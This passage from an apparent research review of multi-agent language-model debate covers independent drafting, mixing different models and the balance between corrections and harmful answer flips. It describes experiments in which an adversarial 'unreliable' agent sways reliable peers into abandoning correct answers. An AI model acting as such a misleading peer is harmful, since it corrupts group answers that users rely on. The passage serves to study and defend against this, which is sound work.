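The decision rule seems to matter less than whether agents work independently first. In these debates, one agent usually wrote a solution and the others tended to refine it without offering their own. Requiring every agent to draft a solution separately raised accuracy on StrategyQA by an average of 3.3 points. A stricter version, in which agents saw only one another's latest solutions and had no other discussion, raised it by 7.4 points under the voting rules. Many peer debates already use the first of these measures, since they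 begin with separate answers.

Two other attempts to encourage independence worked less well. Telling agents to be more critical raised accuracy by only about a point. Letting them share their reasoning but not their final solutions lowered accuracy by 6.4 points and made their answers more alike.

### Including a different model

If all the agents are copies of one model, they may all find the same bad argument convincing. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) tested whether including an agent built on a different model makes a group more resilient to an unreliable participant. They compared three groups of three agents. The first had three reliable copies of one model, and the second had two reliable copies and an unreliable one. The third was the same as the second, except that gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the reliable copies.

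The table covers problems on which every reliable agent started with the right answer. It shows how often at least one of them had a wrong answer after five rounds.

| Main model and problems | All reliable | One unreliable copy | One unreliable copy, one different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1, hard mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
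| GPT-4.1, science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Adding the different model reduced the losses in all three cases. On the mathematics problems, the mixed groups lost fewer right answers than the groups with no unreliable member. This suggests that identical agents often persuade each other to abandon right answers, even when none of them is unreliable.

Part of the improvement may come from gpt-oss-120b itself. It counts as one of the two reliable agents in the mixed group, so the figure would fall if it kept its answers more often than the agent it replaced. It may also be better at these problems. A mixed group whose new model is no more capable than the others would show more clearly whether mixing different models in itself protects the agents.

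A new participant can also be the unreliable one. In groups that started with three reliable Llama agents, the reliable agents ended the mathematics debates with 42% accuracy. Replacing one Llama agent with a reliable gpt-oss-120b raised this to 71%, but an unreliable one lowered it to 22%. On these figures, the replacement pays off on average as long as the chance that the newcomer is unreliable stays below

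(71 − 42) / (71 − 22) = 59%

Nilayam and colleagues calculate a much higher limit from the share of answer changes that ended in a wrong answer. That share was already 89% among the reliable Llama agents, so it could not rise much, and final accuracy is a better measure of the risk. They tested only problems with checkable answers and only one unreliable agent at a time. Several unreliable agents working together, or one whose errors were harder to spot, could do more damage.

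### Resisting bad influence without blocking good

A remedy that makes agents harder to persuade can also stop them from correcting their mistakes. Word limits on a critic can likewise cut a sound objection along with the rhetoric.

Suppose a debate corrects 12 wrong answers and makes 7 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 5. If making every agent more stubborn halves both kinds of change, it also halves the gain. If the debate had corrected 7 and made 12 wrong, the same remedy would halve the loss, but a vote with no debate would avoid it altogether. The remedy is therefore useful mainly when a designer can't tell in advance which debates will do harm.

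A better remedy increases corrections relative to harmful flips. Bao and colleagues measure this balance by dividing the chance that a wrong agent becomes right by the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. On AIME, the ratio was 0.85 in ordinary debate, so right agents were more likely to switch to a wrong answer than wrong agents were to correct theirs. When agents gave advice to specific peers, the ratio rose to 1.96. Hiding labels also improved the balance for Qwen2.5-32B on medical questions, because it prevented a much larger share of harmful flips than of corrections.

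*When Order Matters* describes the same problem in groups of unequal ability, where a strong agent has to resist its weaker peers without suppressing what they can contribute. The strong agent can judge when to give way from a peer's reasoning, if it is able to check that reasoning, but not from a label or a place in the order.
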